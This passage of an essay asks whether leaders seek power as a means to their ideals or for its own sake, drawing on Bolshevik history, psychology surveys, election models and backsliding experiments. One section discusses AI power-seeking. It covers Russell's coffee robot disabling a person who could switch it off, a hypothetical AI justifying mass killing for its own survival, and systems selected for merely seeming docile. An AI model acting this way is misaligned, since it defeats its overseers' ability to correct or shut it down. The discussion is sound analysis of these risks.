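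Lenin fits this description well. The novelist Maxim Gorky recalled him saying that he couldn't listen to Beethoven too often, because it made him want to stroke people's heads at a time when one had to hit them. After an official raised Lenin's salary from 500 to 800 roubles a month, Lenin formally reprimanded him in May 1918.

But Mazlish did not think that his ascetics were selfless. He took from Freud the idea that a leader may not need anyone else's love because he loves himself so much, and he thought that the ascetic identified the self he loved with the cause. Psychoanalytic claims like this are hard to test, but a leader can be both frugal and self-regarding whether or not they are true. Frugality shows only that he isn't in politics for the money. Robespierre rented rooms from a carpenter, and his reputation as "the Incorruptible" helped him more politically than owning a house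 would have. Stalin wore a plain tunic and cared little about money while newspapers compared him to the sun.

Lenin remains the best candidate for a ruler with little ego motive, since he disliked ceremony and complained when newspapers glorified him. His judgments of possible successors are a harder test of his motives. In notes dated December 1922 and January 1923, when he was seriously ill, he called Trotsky perhaps the ablest man on the Central Committee but too self-assured. He found faults in five other leading Bolsheviks, recommended removing Stalin as general secretary, and named no successor.

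Kotkin doubts that Lenin dictated these notes, though most historians accept them. If they are genuine, Lenin may have judged his allies honestly and been right to worry, especially about Stalin. But we would also expect such notes from a man who sincerely found a reason to reject every ally. He proposed adding dozens of workers to the Central Committee, which would have spread power more widely but put no one in his place.

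### Right with the party

Some Bolsheviks claimed to have given up their own judgement. In May 1924 Trotsky's rivals demanded that he admit he had been wrong to attack the party's growing bureaucracy. He told the party congress that "one can be right only with the party, and through the party," because history had created no other way to put what was right into practice.

Stalin replied at the congress that the party often made mistakes. Taken literally, Trotsky's statement would rule out personal ego as a motive, since he would have no views of his own to be proud of. But he refused to say that his criticisms had been mistaken, and that autumn he published an essay that embarrassed his rivals by recalling that they had opposed the October rising.

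Some of Trotsky's supporters came closest to living by his principle. After defeating them, Stalin adopted a programme of rapid industrialisation that resembled their own. In 1928 and 1929 many of them, including Yevgeni Preobrazhensky and Piatakov, gave up their opposition and went back to work for him. His government shot both men in 1937. Those who returned seem to have cared more about the programme than about who led it, as someone who wanted power purely as a means would. They also had selfish reasons, because surrender let them return from exile or disgrace to good jobs.

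Even if their surrender was selfless, they were indifferent only to who led the party, and did not consider joining another one. A person can stop wanting glory for himself and still want it for his party, resent insults to it, and hate the thought of other socialists succeeding where it failed. The G in the inequality then belongs to the party instead of the leader, but it has the same effect, since the party will want to rule even when its rivals are just as good. Trotsky compared his attitude to the English saying "my country, right or wrong", and most people would say a patriot with that attitude has pride.

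### Measuring the motive

Psychologists have tried to measure such motives without relying on biographers. In *Leader Appeal, Leader Performance, and the Motive Profiles of Leaders and Followers* (1987), David Winter scored the first inaugural addresses of American presidents from Washington to Reagan. Coders counted references to power, such as descriptions of someone acting forcefully on others, trying to persuade them or worrying about reputation, and adjusted the count for length. Presidents with higher scores tended to receive higher ratings from historians and to take the country into war. The correlations were moderate, and the sample contained fewer than forty men.

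An advantage of Winter's method is that it uses words from before the events it predicts. However, a president who wants to end poverty must also talk about persuading and directing people, so he would score high even if he disliked the job. The method measures how much a leader thinks about power, but it can't distinguish wanting power as a means from wanting it for its own sake.

Ann Krispenz and Alex Bertrams proposed the "dark-ego-vehicle principle", the idea that some people with narcissistic or similar traits use activism to gain status, admiration or a chance to dominate others. They based it on two online surveys of Americans, reported in *Understanding left-wing authoritarianism* (2024).

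In their first survey, 391 people answered questions about narcissism, altruistic acts and left-wing authoritarianism. Part of the authoritarianism questionnaire measured support for overthrowing and punishing those in power, with items such as "The rich should be stripped of their belongings and status". This support correlated at 0.25 with antagonistic narcissism, which involves manipulation, entitlement and lack of empathy. After the researchers controlled for age, gender, altruism, other forms of narcissism and the tendency to give flattering answers, people one standard deviation higher in antagonistic narcissism scored on average 0.18 standard deviations higher on support for overthrow. Altruism did not reliably predict that support.

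In the second survey, of 377 people, Krispenz and Bertrams used a different questionnaire and found a link with psychopathy instead of narcissism. Commitment to social justice did not predict support for overthrow, and they inferred that some activists do not really want justice or equality.

That inference has not held up well. Alexandra Cook, Bertolt Meyer and Frank Asbrock reanalysed the second survey with a statistical model that estimates all the overlapping traits together. They found that more narcissistic people were less likely to support overthrow, and that people committed to social justice scored higher on left-wing authoritarianism (Dolan, 2026, *Narcissists are actually less likely to endorse left-wing authoritarianism, study finds*). The link with psychopathy remained, but one item used to measure it concerns trouble with the law, which protesters may have for other reasons.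 Because the narcissism result changes sign with the choice of model, it is a poor basis for judging anyone's sincerity.

Studies of activism have also given mixed results. *Dark-ego-vehicle principle* (Bertrams and Krispenz, 2023) reports that narcissism predicted involvement in campaigns against sexual assault. In a study of gay rights activism reported by PsyPost, narcissism was linked to activism mainly through a wish to display virtue, and there was little sign that a wish to dominate mattered. But in feminist activism, PsyPost reported separately, the influential trait was exploitativeness, which includes an inclination to dominate.

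The German psychologist Hannes Zacher surveyed 839 employed Germans once and found that the more narcissistic were more active (Zacher, 2023, *The dark side of environmental activism*). He then surveyed 1,998 people and reached 1,199 of them again a year later. Narcissism in the first year did not predict activism in the second, but taking part in activist groups predicted higher narcissism later (reported in Dolan, 2025, *Participating in activist groups linked to increased narcissism and psychopathy over time*). If that is right, some of the vanity seen in committed activists may be a result of their activism rather than the reason for it.

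These surveys are weak evidence about Lenin or Robespierre. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation between people, so it barely helps to predict what any one person wants. The respondents were also mostly ordinary employees and online volunteers, and agreeing that the rich should lose their belongings is very different from taking command of a state. Leaders are a tiny and unusual group, and what draws people to a march may differ from what brings a few of them to power. Krispenz and Bertrams tested a small part of that difference in a later survey of 1,145 Americans. They expected narcissistic grandiosity to be more strongly linked to leading environmental campaigns than to joining them, but it was not.

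## Could evolution, habit or selection explain the ambition instead?

Biographers and psychologists mostly look for motives that a leader could report if he were candid. But a leader might be candid about his ideal and still want power for a reason he is unaware of. Evolution may have given him the wish to rule, years in office may have produced it, or his party may have promoted him because he already had it.

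### An honest revolutionary

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky offered an evolutionary explanation of why revolutionaries so often come to resemble the rulers they overthrow. In his account, a man who becomes chief of a small ancestral tribe can take several wives and give his children more of the meat, so he will probably leave more descendants than other men. But nobody will support a candidate who gives that as his reason for wanting to be chief. He could lie, but people are imperfect liars and the others might notice.

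A man who sincerely believes that the present chiefs are corrupt and that the tribe needs him has no lie to hide. Yudkowsky argued that selection could therefore favour men who believe this when they are young and discover only after winning that they enjoy power. The new chief still thinks he is serving the tribe, though he now thinks it right that he should have extra wives and his children extra help. His descendants inherit both his indignation and his taste for power, and in time one of them comes to believe the same about the chiefs of his own day.

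The revolutionary doesn't plan any of this, even unconsciously. He acts on feelings that happened to help his ancestors reproduce. If Yudkowsky is right, a person's conviction that he ought to seize power is poor evidence that he ought to. Yudkowsky's *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) compares such a person to a computer running on "corrupted hardware", and recommends the seemingly paradoxical rule that people who care about the tribe should never cheat their way into power, even when the tribe would gain from it. The rule still rests on consequences, because biased people who follow it will do less harm than biased people who trust their own calculations. Yudkowsky adds that creatures with the opposite bias, who overestimated the harm they did to others, would need the opposite rule to keep them from, for example, giving up breathing for fear of using someone else's oxygen.

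In the inequality, this bias would raise a leader's estimate of q_us or lower his estimate of q_other. The zealot with V at 1,000 needed a lead of only 0.04, so a bias of five percentage points could persuade him to attempt a coup against rivals who were just as good as he was. The moderate with V at 100 would need a bias of more than forty points.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that his account might look like a just-so story. The most important objection, which he raised himself, is that hunter-gatherer bands tend to be more egalitarian than farming tribes, and their members resist anyone who tries to rise far above the rest. If there was seldom a chief, an ambitious man had little to win. Smaller advantages in influence might still have helped him leave descendants, but that is a different account from the one about seizing the tribe.

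His readers added others. One asked whether the young Stalin would have objected to sending opponents to labour camps if it preserved communism. If not, power didn't corrupt his ideal, because the ideal already permitted the camps. Another reader said that Hitler and Stalin seemed to use their power to get more power and hurt supposed enemies, rather than for the indulgences that evolution should have made them want. A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Why Does Power Corrupt?*, a later repost of the account, proposed something close to a test. Rulers surrounded by yes-men can go wrong in any direction, since nobody corrects their odd ideas, but evolved corruption should converge on a few things, such as having many sexual partners. Collectivisation looks much more like the error of a ruler whom nobody corrects.

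Another objection, from one reader, is that power helps with nearly any goal, so an intelligent creature needs no special instinct to want it. He thought only a wish for power *over other people* called for an evolutionary explanation, and he doubted that evolution could have produced a wish to rule millions, since nobody's ancestors had the chance. He also noted that few people seek power on any significant scale.

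Yudkowsky replied to the doubters that people do find power sweet, and that the feeling must have come from somewhere. He had felt it himself after a reporter wrote an unfair article about him. He wrote his own account for possible publication and realised that he could make the reporter look bad without anyone stopping him, which gave him a rush of pleasure that took several minutes to fade. One reader was so surprised by the word "sweet" that he polled the others to see if they felt the same. Even if most people do, the feeling could be learned, because power has brought most people things they like since childhood.

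### Would a machine inherit it?

Yudkowsky inferred that power would not corrupt a well-designed AI. He compared such a system becoming corrupt to its "starting to bleed red blood", because the tendency depends on particular circuits that human genes build.

This rules out less than it seems to. An AI without the bias would not need the rule that guards against it, and Yudkowsky accepted that such an AI might rightly push one person in front of a train to save five. One reader of the essay imagined a benevolent AI that believed it was humanity's only protection against hostile ones, and suggested that it could surely justify killing a million people to protect itself. Another reader answered that a lone superintelligence could stay in control by much less drastic means. Neither reader assumed that the machine would enjoy power. The first reader's case for killing relied only on the AI's belief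 that it was indispensable and a comparison of the number of lives at stake.

Other readers doubted that corruption requires human brain circuits. One argued that morality is a way for parties of roughly equal strength to settle their conflicts, so any agent that becomes much stronger than the rest has less reason to compromise, whatever its psychology. Another thought that designers were unlikely to build the human bias into an AI on purpose but might create something similar by accident.

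Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador reached a more reassuring conclusion from a similar premise. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), they argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in primate history, but that intelligence does not produce that drive by itself. Female Asian elephants, for example, are among the cleverest animals yet live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. Since AI systems never went through natural selection, LeCun and Zador saw no reason for them to want to take over.

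In the online exchange preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied with a toy problem in which a robot's only reward comes from delivering coffee. A person nearby may switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person.

Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the person would interfere with probability ε. The robot can expect 1 − ε if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button, so it presses the button however small ε is, although nobody gave it emotions or a survival instinct. Zador objected that real attacks on people are risky, because people retaliate. If pressing the button brings a probability r that someone stops the robot, pressing is worth 1 − r, so the robot presses only when r is smaller than ε. With a 1 per cent chance of interference and a 5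 per cent chance of retaliation, it would leave the person alone. Zador also suggested that an all-powerful robot could instead put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things researchers are trying to avoid.

LeCun first answered that the robot would stop trying to preserve itself once it had delivered the coffee. He was right about the toy problem, but he was also conceding that the robot would try to preserve itself until then. Likewise, a leader who wants power only as a means should lose interest in it when the work is finished. LeCun also argued that derived goals are much weaker than built-in ones, since otherwise solitary animals such as orangutans would try to dominate each other too. But an orangutan that finds its own food has little to gain from giving orders, so Russell's argument doesn't imply that it would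 try.

Much of the rest of the exchange was about whether designers could write objectives with adequate safeguards. LeCun thought only very foolish people would leave them out, and Russell replied that companies were already giving powerful systems the wrong objectives. That disagreement is important, but it has little to do with where ambition comes from.

The two arguments explain different things. LeCun and Zador's helps explain why some people like to rank above others even when rank is of no use to them, while Russell's explains why an agent with no such liking would protect its position when a task depended on it. A minister who quarrels over his seat at a banquet is behaving as LeCun and Zador would expect. If he also blocks a rival's bill because it would wreck his own, Russell's argument explains that. So machines' lack of an evolved appetite for rank removes one source of ambition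 but not the other. In people, it is much harder to remove either source and see what remains.

### When a means becomes part of the end

John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), described how someone could begin by wanting power as a means and end by wanting it for itself. His main example was money, which is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles. Because money buys other things, people come to associate it with them, and eventually many want to possess it more than they want to spend it. Their desire for money can even grow while their desires for the things it buys are fading.

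Mill thought much the same happens with power and fame. He allowed that, unlike money, they give some immediate pleasure of their own, but he thought they attract people mostly because they help so much in getting everything else people want. The means then become part of the end, sometimes a more important part than anything they were means to.

The philosopher G. E. Moore objected in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), that this contradicts Mill's claim that people desire nothing but pleasure. Moore had a point, but the observation about misers doesn't depend on Mill's ethics.

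Unlike Yudkowsky's revolutionary, Mill's leader at first derives his ambition from his ideal, so he is a genuine example of instrumental convergence when he takes power. The difference appears later. The faction in office from before had p at 0.9, V at 100 and the two sides at 18 and 12. If its officials deteriorate until q_us is 0.45 against the rivals' 0.4, the left side falls to 4.5, below 12, and the faction should leave. But if its leader has come to value office itself at 10, which is far too little to have made him start a revolution, that adds 0.9 × 10 = 9, which brings the left side to 13.5, and he stays.

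Mill also described a second route. A person can continue to will something out of habit after he has stopped desiring it, without developing any new pleasure in it. A ruler of this kind might find his work tedious and no longer think much about the ideal, but still govern every day.

Training might do something similar to a machine. If a system succeeds at thousands of tasks by first acquiring money, access or information, training could reinforce the acquiring along with the success, until the system seeks those things even when no task requires them. Carlsmith set this possibility aside. Such a system would resemble Mill's miser more than Omohundro's chess robot, which seeks resources only to win games.

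Whole parties may change in this way too. The sociologist Robert Michels, in *Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from his book *Political Parties* (1911), described how organisations that began with equal members ended up with permanent rulers. He had been a member of the German Social Democrats, then the largest socialist party in the world. Thousands of people cannot run a party by discussion, so they choose delegates, who learn about taxation, foreign policy and procedure until ordinary members can no longer replace them. Officials who have held a post for some time come to regard it as their property.

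Many officials also had a lot to lose. Michels recorded the careers of 141 students from the party's training school in Berlin. Of these, 52 already worked for the movement and 49 found posts in it when the course ended. The other 40 had to return to manual labour, and he observed that people in that position often became discontented with the party.

According to Michels, even the radicals accepted this hierarchy, because they regarded organisation as the only means of achieving socialism. Where democracy and organisation conflicted, they thought it better to give up democracy. At this stage they still valued organisation for the sake of socialism. Michels concluded that the organisation later became an end in itself, so that a revolutionary party would avoid any action that might endanger it.

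Michels also noticed that when critics attacked leaders, the leaders offered to resign and their followers begged them to stay. In 1864 the German socialist Ferdinand Lassalle threatened to give up his presidency after a colleague proposed a change in the rules, and his association expelled the colleague. In 1906, 24 of Italy's 27 socialist deputies resigned their seats in a dispute with their own members, and voters re-elected all but three. Michels thought that such resignations strengthened leaders even when they were sincere. Stalin's six offers to resign in the 1920s fit this pattern closely, which is another reason not to read them as signs of indifference to power.

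Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) grants that large parties tend to come under the control of their professionals, but disputes that this is an "iron law". The law is hard to test as Michels states it, because he counts it as oligarchy when leaders defy their members and usually treats it as a trick for keeping their positions when they give way. He also puts more weight on leaders becoming technically indispensable than on a change in their motives, and a leader who clings to office because nobody else understands the accounts may be right to stay.

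### Who gets promoted

A movement can become more ambitious without anyone in it changing. Suppose a fifth of a party's members love office and the rest see it as a duty, and those who love it are twice as likely to win each promotion. Among members promoted three times, the share who love office is 1.6 / (1.6 + 0.8), or two thirds.

Friedrich Hayek (1944), in *Why the Worst Get on Top*, argued that totalitarian governments select officials who are willing to do harm. The work includes deceiving people, spying on them and shooting hostages, which people with ordinary morals are reluctant to do, so "the readiness to do bad things becomes a path to promotion and power". Such posts also offer little to an idealist, because the supreme leader decides the ends and wants assistants with no convictions that might get in the way. The only rewards left in the work are power for its own sake and the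 pleasure of belonging to an immensely strong machine.

Hayek didn't think the whole movement consisted of such people. He compared the moral fervour of ordinary Nazis and communists to that of the great religious movements, and believed that many approved of terrible acts out of unselfish devotion. He also thought the older socialist parties had lacked the ruthlessness their programme required, which in Carlsmith's terms means their inhibition was too strong. He noted that in both Germany and Italy these parties had refused to take responsibility for governing before the fascists succeeded.

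But Hayek's argument explains low inhibition much better than it explains love of power, which is a different trait. A zealot who would shoot hostages for the cause passes the same test as a man who enjoys being obeyed. Hayek excludes the zealot from the lower posts because his convictions might clash with the leader's, but that reason doesn't apply when their convictions agree. The argument also explains little about the leader himself, since nobody promoted him.

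The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in *Does power corrupt?*, suspects that corrupt people gaining power is a more robust pattern than power corrupting good people. She points out that the two call for nearly opposite conduct. If power corrupts, good people should avoid it, but if corrupt people merely tend to win it, good people should try to accumulate it to compensate. The problem with the second piece of advice is that everyone who believes he is good will think it applies to him, as Robespierre would have.

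Selection may also act on the ideals. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that an ideology that justifies any means to a distant reward has an advantage, because its followers can concentrate on gaining power now and promise the benefits for later. In that case, every follower might be reasoning correctly from the ideal when he seeks power, and selection would explain only why so many of the ideals whose followers gain power are of this type.

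The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that competition will produce selfish AI systems. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, summarise and dispute his argument. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that they differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and that those differences are partly inherited. Hendrycks thinks AI systems in a competitive market will meet all three conditions, and that selection usually favours selfishness and dominance.

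Boudry and Friederich reply that the conditions are minimal and that it matters how selection happens. Developers choose which systems to copy, borrow features across lineages and redesign systems in large steps, so breeding domestic animals is a better comparison. A breeder can choose docile animals, and competition between breeders doesn't have to make the animals fierce. But Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion for AIs that "go feral", meaning systems that reproduce without human supervision and compete to stay alive.

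Domestication is a reasonable comparison, but it protects people only as far as they can judge what they are selecting. In Yudkowsky's story, intelligent agents also did the selecting. The tribe supported men who seemed devoted to its welfare, and got men who were sincerely devoted until they held power. Developers who reward AI systems for seeming docile in tests could make the same mistake, even if no system ever escapes human selection.

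### Seizure, office and succession

The three mechanisms and straightforward derivation from the goal predict different things at different times.

| Source of the ambition | At the seizure of power | In office | At succession |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | Sincere, and willing to let an equal rival govern | Leaves when power stops serving the goal | Prefers the ablest believer |
| Evolution | Sincere, but underrates rivals | Soon enjoys privileges and finds reasons to stay | Favours relatives and close allies |
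| Habit | Same as for the goal | Grows more reluctant to leave each year | Delays it, though a new leader starts afresh |
| Selection | Depends on whom the struggle attracted | Individuals stay the same while newer officials differ | Heirs want office more than the founders did |

Private letters that prove a leader's sincerity help little here, because he could have written the same letters under any of the four explanations. Timing is more useful. Lenin's government dissolved the Constituent Assembly about ten weeks after taking power, and Robespierre spent only a year on the Committee of Public Safety. Neither man had been in office long enough for habit to explain much, and both belonged to the generation that made the revolution, so they didn't inherit a comfortable, established regime.

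Habit is a much more plausible explanation in Khomeini's case. After nearly nine years in power, he had stopped treating government as only a means of enforcing divine law and made it part of that law, almost exactly the change Mill described. But this change could also have been a reasoned response to what he had learned about governing. To tell which explanation is right, a historian would need to know whether Khomeini would have accepted the same doctrine from a rival in his office.

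Selection fits the later Soviet Union best. People who joined the Bolsheviks before 1917 risked prison and exile, while those who joined a few years later could hope for a career. Lenin complained in 1920 that careerists inevitably try to get into a governing party, and in 1921 the party expelled well over a hundred thousand members, partly to get rid of them. This supports the idea that successors valued office more than the founders had. But selection can't explain why the founders wanted power, and it fits Stalin poorly, since he did most to entrench the regime but had joined before 1917 and been exiled to Siberia.

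The evolutionary account makes the strongest prediction about succession. If ambition evolved because power helped people leave more descendants, rulers should tend to hand power to their families. North Korea's Kim Il Sung passed power to his son, and Cuba's Fidel Castro passed it to his brother. But Lenin had no children, and Stalin groomed none of his to succeed him. Even a dynasty is ambiguous evidence, because a ruler who cares only about the cause may choose his son as the person whose loyalty to it he can judge best.

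A disposition that all people share also cannot easily explain why they behave so differently. The Mensheviks had the same ancestry as the Bolsheviks, yet they declined power in July 1917. Yudkowsky can answer that people can resist the temptation, as he thought George Washington did. But then something else must explain why some took power and others declined it, and in Russia the most visible difference between the two parties was what they believed about the revolution.

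## What do models and experiments on ordinary politics show?

Historians can't test what the Mensheviks would have done with Lenin's beliefs, but political scientists can run similar tests on a smaller scale. In a mathematical model of an election, they can stipulate that candidates value office only for the chance to carry out their policies. In an experiment, they can change what people believe about their opponents and see whether this makes them more or less willing to break democratic rules.

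### Candidates who care only about policy

In 1957 the economist Anthony Downs analysed elections between candidates who want only to win and will adopt whatever policies help. In *Candidate Motivation* (1983), the economist Donald Wittman gave candidates both policy preferences and an interest in winning, and argued that recent studies fitted this mixture but not Downs's model. In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert showed that candidates who care only about policy often behave almost exactly as Downs's candidates do.

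A small example shows why. Policies lie on a line from 0 to 1. One candidate, Left, wants 0, and her rival, Right, wants 1. Each suffers a loss equal to the distance between the policy they want and the one the winner carries out. Before the election, Left commits to a platform a and Right to a platform b. The median voter has as many voters on one side as on the other. Every voter chooses the nearer platform, so whoever wins over the median voter gets a majority.

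If both candidates knew that the median voter was at 0.5, they would end up there. Suppose Right offers 0.7. Left can win with 0.31, and Right can then win with 0.68. Each has a reason to move slightly closer to the centre than the other, until both are at 0.5.

Real candidates don't know exactly where the median voter is. Suppose that the position could be anywhere between 0.5 − w and 0.5 + w, with equal probability. Left wins if the median voter is to the left of the midpoint between the platforms, so her chance of winning is

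P = [(a + b)/2 − (0.5 − w)] / 2w.

Her expected loss is Pa + (1 − P)b, which equals b − P(b − a). She therefore wants to make P(b − a) as large as possible, which is her chance of winning multiplied by the difference that winning makes to policy. Moving towards Right raises P at a rate of 1/(4w), but it also makes victory worth less to her. The two effects balance when

(b − a)/4w = P.

For Right, the same reasoning gives (b − a)/4w = 1 − P. Both equations hold only if P is 0.5, so the platforms are 2w apart and their midpoint is 0.5. Left offers 0.5 − w and Right offers 0.5 + w.

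With w at 0.25, the platforms are 0.25 and 0.75. With w at 0.05, they are 0.45 and 0.55, and as w falls to zero both candidates end up at 0.5, like Downs's office-seekers. Left has then moved halfway to her rival's ideal to compete for an office she doesn't enjoy. She does so because any other platform would have served her ideal worse, though an observer might well call her an opportunist.

Adding a desire for office to the model shows more clearly why motives are hard to infer from conduct. Suppose both candidates also value holding office at E, in the same units as the policy loss. The distance between the platforms becomes 2w − E. With w at 0.25 and E at 0.1, Left offers 0.3 and Right offers 0.7. Two candidates who care nothing for office would choose the same platforms if slightly better polls reduced w to 0.2. Someone who knew only the platforms therefore couldn't tell whether the candidates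 were mildly ambitious or selfless.

An extreme platform also doesn't prove that a candidate is sincere. In the usual models, a candidate who takes an extreme position loses the election and control of policy to the other side, but *Polarization and pandering in common interest elections* presents a model in which candidates can move far apart even when they badly want to win.

### What a policy-seeker won't do to win

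The model also shows a limit to how far a goal will push someone towards power. Here are some of Left's options when w is 0.25 and Right offers 0.75.

| Left's platform | Her chance of winning | Her expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (her ideal) | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.74 |

Left could almost guarantee a win by offering 0.74, as a pure office-seeker would. She refuses because she would then have to carry out Right's programme. She even prefers a 50 per cent chance of winning with 0.25 to a 75 per cent chance with 0.5. Winning office is useful for almost any policy goal, as the instrumental convergence thesis would predict, but she doesn't try to maximise her chance of winning.

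However, her restraint depends on the model's assumptions that she has to keep the promises in her platform and can't cancel the election. Her expected loss from a fair contest is 0.5 whatever w is, but it would be zero if she could impose her ideal policy without one. If she had no inhibition about doing so, she would therefore accept any other harm worth less than 0.5 to escape elections altogether. Caring only about policy leads her to campaign as a moderate, but it also gives her a strong reason to seize power.

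The model also assumes that both candidates are already standing. Suppose instead that standing takes money and effort, and that the winner carries out his or her own ideal. If nobody opposes Right, he wins and Left's loss is 1. If Left stands and has an even chance of winning, her expected loss falls to 0.5, so she should stand unless she values that money and effort at more than 0.5. But if an ally whose ideal is 0.1 is already standing with the same chance, Left's expected loss is 0.55, and taking the ally's place would reduce it by only 0.05. So people who care only about policy should be fairly reluctant to compete with allies, which is roughly what Plato expected of good rulers.

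Candidates who love office have no such reluctance, and they may also be better at winning. *Political Motivations* (Callander 2008) models elections in which each candidate may be motivated by either office or policy, and it includes what the winner does once elected. Office-seekers had a limited advantage, and policy-seekers still won a significant share of the elections. If real elections work this way, they make office-seekers more common among politicians without driving out policy-seekers. Callander assumed the candidates' motives, so we can't learn from the model how many real politicians are of either kind.

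### Breaking the rules before the other side does

Many Americans tell researchers they value democracy, yet vote for politicians who undermine it. Braley, Lenz, Adjodah and colleagues (2023), in *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*, proposed that these voters do so partly because they fear the other party will break the rules first.

The researchers first surveyed 1,973 Americans about seven undemocratic acts, such as limiting the number of polling stations and banning rallies. According to MIT News' *Facing up to democratic distrust*, Democrats were willing to accept 1.5 of the acts on average and thought Republicans would accept 5.0. Republicans were willing to accept 1.2 and thought Democrats would accept 5.2. People who expected worse from their opponents were more willing to break the rules themselves, even after the researchers controlled for strength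 of party loyalty, extreme policy views, ethnic antagonism and dislike of the other party.

The causation behind that correlation could easily run the other way, because someone who wants to ban rallies has a motive to think badly of the people who hold them. Braley and colleagues therefore ran two experiments, with 2,543 and 1,848 participants. They asked participants seven questions about the other side's commitment to democracy. After each answer, they told one group what supporters of the other party had actually said in surveys, and gave the control group no such feedback.

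In the first experiment, people who got the feedback rated their opponents' willingness to break the rules at 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.64 in the control group. They also became less willing to break the rules themselves and less willing to vote for candidates who would. The second experiment produced similar results with a format that made it harder for participants to anticipate the later questions.

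In an essay with the same title, the researchers compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two sides betray each other even though both would gain from cooperating. The comparison is slightly off, because in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by betraying the other whatever it expects the other to do, so reassuring news would change nothing. Their argument fits an assurance game, in which each side prefers to keep the rules as long as the other does. The following numbers give the value of each outcome to one side.

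| | Opponents keep the rules | Opponents break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| We keep the rules | 10 | 0 |
| We break the rules | 7 | 3 |

If r is the chance that opponents will break the rules, keeping the rules is worth 10(1 − r) and breaking them is worth 7(1 − r) + 3r. Keeping them is better whenever r is below 0.5. Someone who thinks r is 0.6 will break the rules, but will keep them after learning that r is really 0.4.

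Suppose that this person enjoys dominating others, so that breaking the rules while opponents keep them is worth 12 instead of 7. Breaking the rules is then worth 12 − 9r, which is more than the 10 − 10r from keeping them at every value of r. Learning that opponents are less likely to break the rules would not change this person's choice, because it never depended on fear of them. So if an appetite for power were the only reason people supported breaking the rules, Braley and colleagues' feedback should not have changed that support.

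A taste for power could still be part of the cause. If the value of dominating is 9, the person keeps the rules only when r is below 0.25, so a fairly mild suspicion is enough for them to break the rules. People with some taste for power may need less evidence against their rivals before they act. They may also believe such evidence more readily, and the experiments can't show where the participants' original beliefs came from.

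A more mundane explanation is also possible. A person who learns that few opponents would ban a rally may feel embarrassed to admit that he would, because it now seems abnormal. His answer could then change even if he was never afraid of the other party.

### Do the results hold up?

The finding has held up in some large tests. *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024) compared 25 short treatments on 32,059 Americans. Braley and colleagues' correction reduced support for undemocratic practices the most, by 5.8 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Average support among people who received no treatment was 26.5.

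*Replication of "Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding"* (Freitag, Kiemes and Wuttke, 2025) adapted the experiment to Germany, which has several large parties. On a scale from 0 to 1, willingness to break the rules was 0.25 in the control group and 0.19 among people who received the correction, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations and slightly larger than in the American original. *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices* (Druckman, Kang and colleagues, 2023) found a similar effect among elected politicians, who are much more like the people who might seize power than ordinary voters are.

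Other results are less encouraging. In *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support* (Druckman, 2023), the correction had no effect when it was accompanied by competing information. *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills* (Dias, Aarslew and colleagues, 2024) combined 67 statistical tests from 12 earlier studies and found only weak evidence that such corrections work. In its own experiments, with 2,846 participants, corrections had no consistent effect on support for undemocratic practices or violence.

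Dias and colleagues also tracked 9,810 people and found that their views of the other party fluctuated a good deal. They inferred that these views are too weakly held to be a major cause of hostility. Voelkel and colleagues' follow-up is consistent with this, since after two weeks the successful treatments retained on average only 7 per cent of their original effect on support for undemocratic practices.

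These results probably mean that a change in belief can change support for breaking the rules, but that a few minutes of feedback seldom changes beliefs for long. Revolutionaries' beliefs may be more lasting. By 1917 Lenin had been quarrelling with the Mensheviks for fourteen years, and his distrust of them, accurate or not, didn't vary from month to month.

One of the failed treatments complicates the account based on fear. Voelkel and colleagues told some participants that their own party dominated American politics and would continue to do so. This increased their support for undemocratic acts, though it should have reassured them if people support such acts because they dread what their rivals will do in office. They might have enjoyed the thought of dominating or concluded that their side could get away with more. But the researchers doubted that the increases caused by some treatments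 had a single cause, because these increases were concentrated in different political groups.

Dislike of opponents appears to explain little of people's support for undemocratic practices, such as closing the other party's polling stations. Twenty-three of the 25 treatments reduced hostility towards the other party, but only six reduced support for such practices. Across all the treatments, the two effects correlated at just 0.25.

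It also seems harder to change people's opinion of their own party than of other parties. *Perceived Democraticness of Parties From Citizens' Perspectives* describes a Canadian experiment about the 2022 truckers' protest. Reminding voters of their own party's undemocratic behaviour did not lower their opinion of its commitment to democracy. A similar reminder about another party did lower their opinion of that party, but only among people with strong views on the protest, a pattern the researchers had not predicted. In terms of the earlier inequality, people may revise q_other more readily than q_us.

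### Party before democracy

Voters are useful for studying motives because they receive no office and very little admiration when their party wins. If they still tolerate undemocratic conduct to get the policies they want, the usual ego motives can't explain much of their tolerance.

Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America*, asked Americans to choose between pairs of imaginary candidates. They varied the candidates' parties and policies, and gave some candidates an undemocratic position. Candidates with such a position lost about 11.7 per cent of their vote share on average. In the pairings that most resembled real elections, where party and policy usually go together, they lost only 3.5 per cent. Only about 13 per cent of respondents would vote for the other party's candidate because their own party's candidate held an undemocratic position.

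Even the most centrist voters would accept at most a 10 to 15 per cent increase in the distance between their own views and a candidate's in order to choose the more democratic candidate. They behave a little like the zealot, giving democratic rules some weight but letting a modest policy gain outweigh them.

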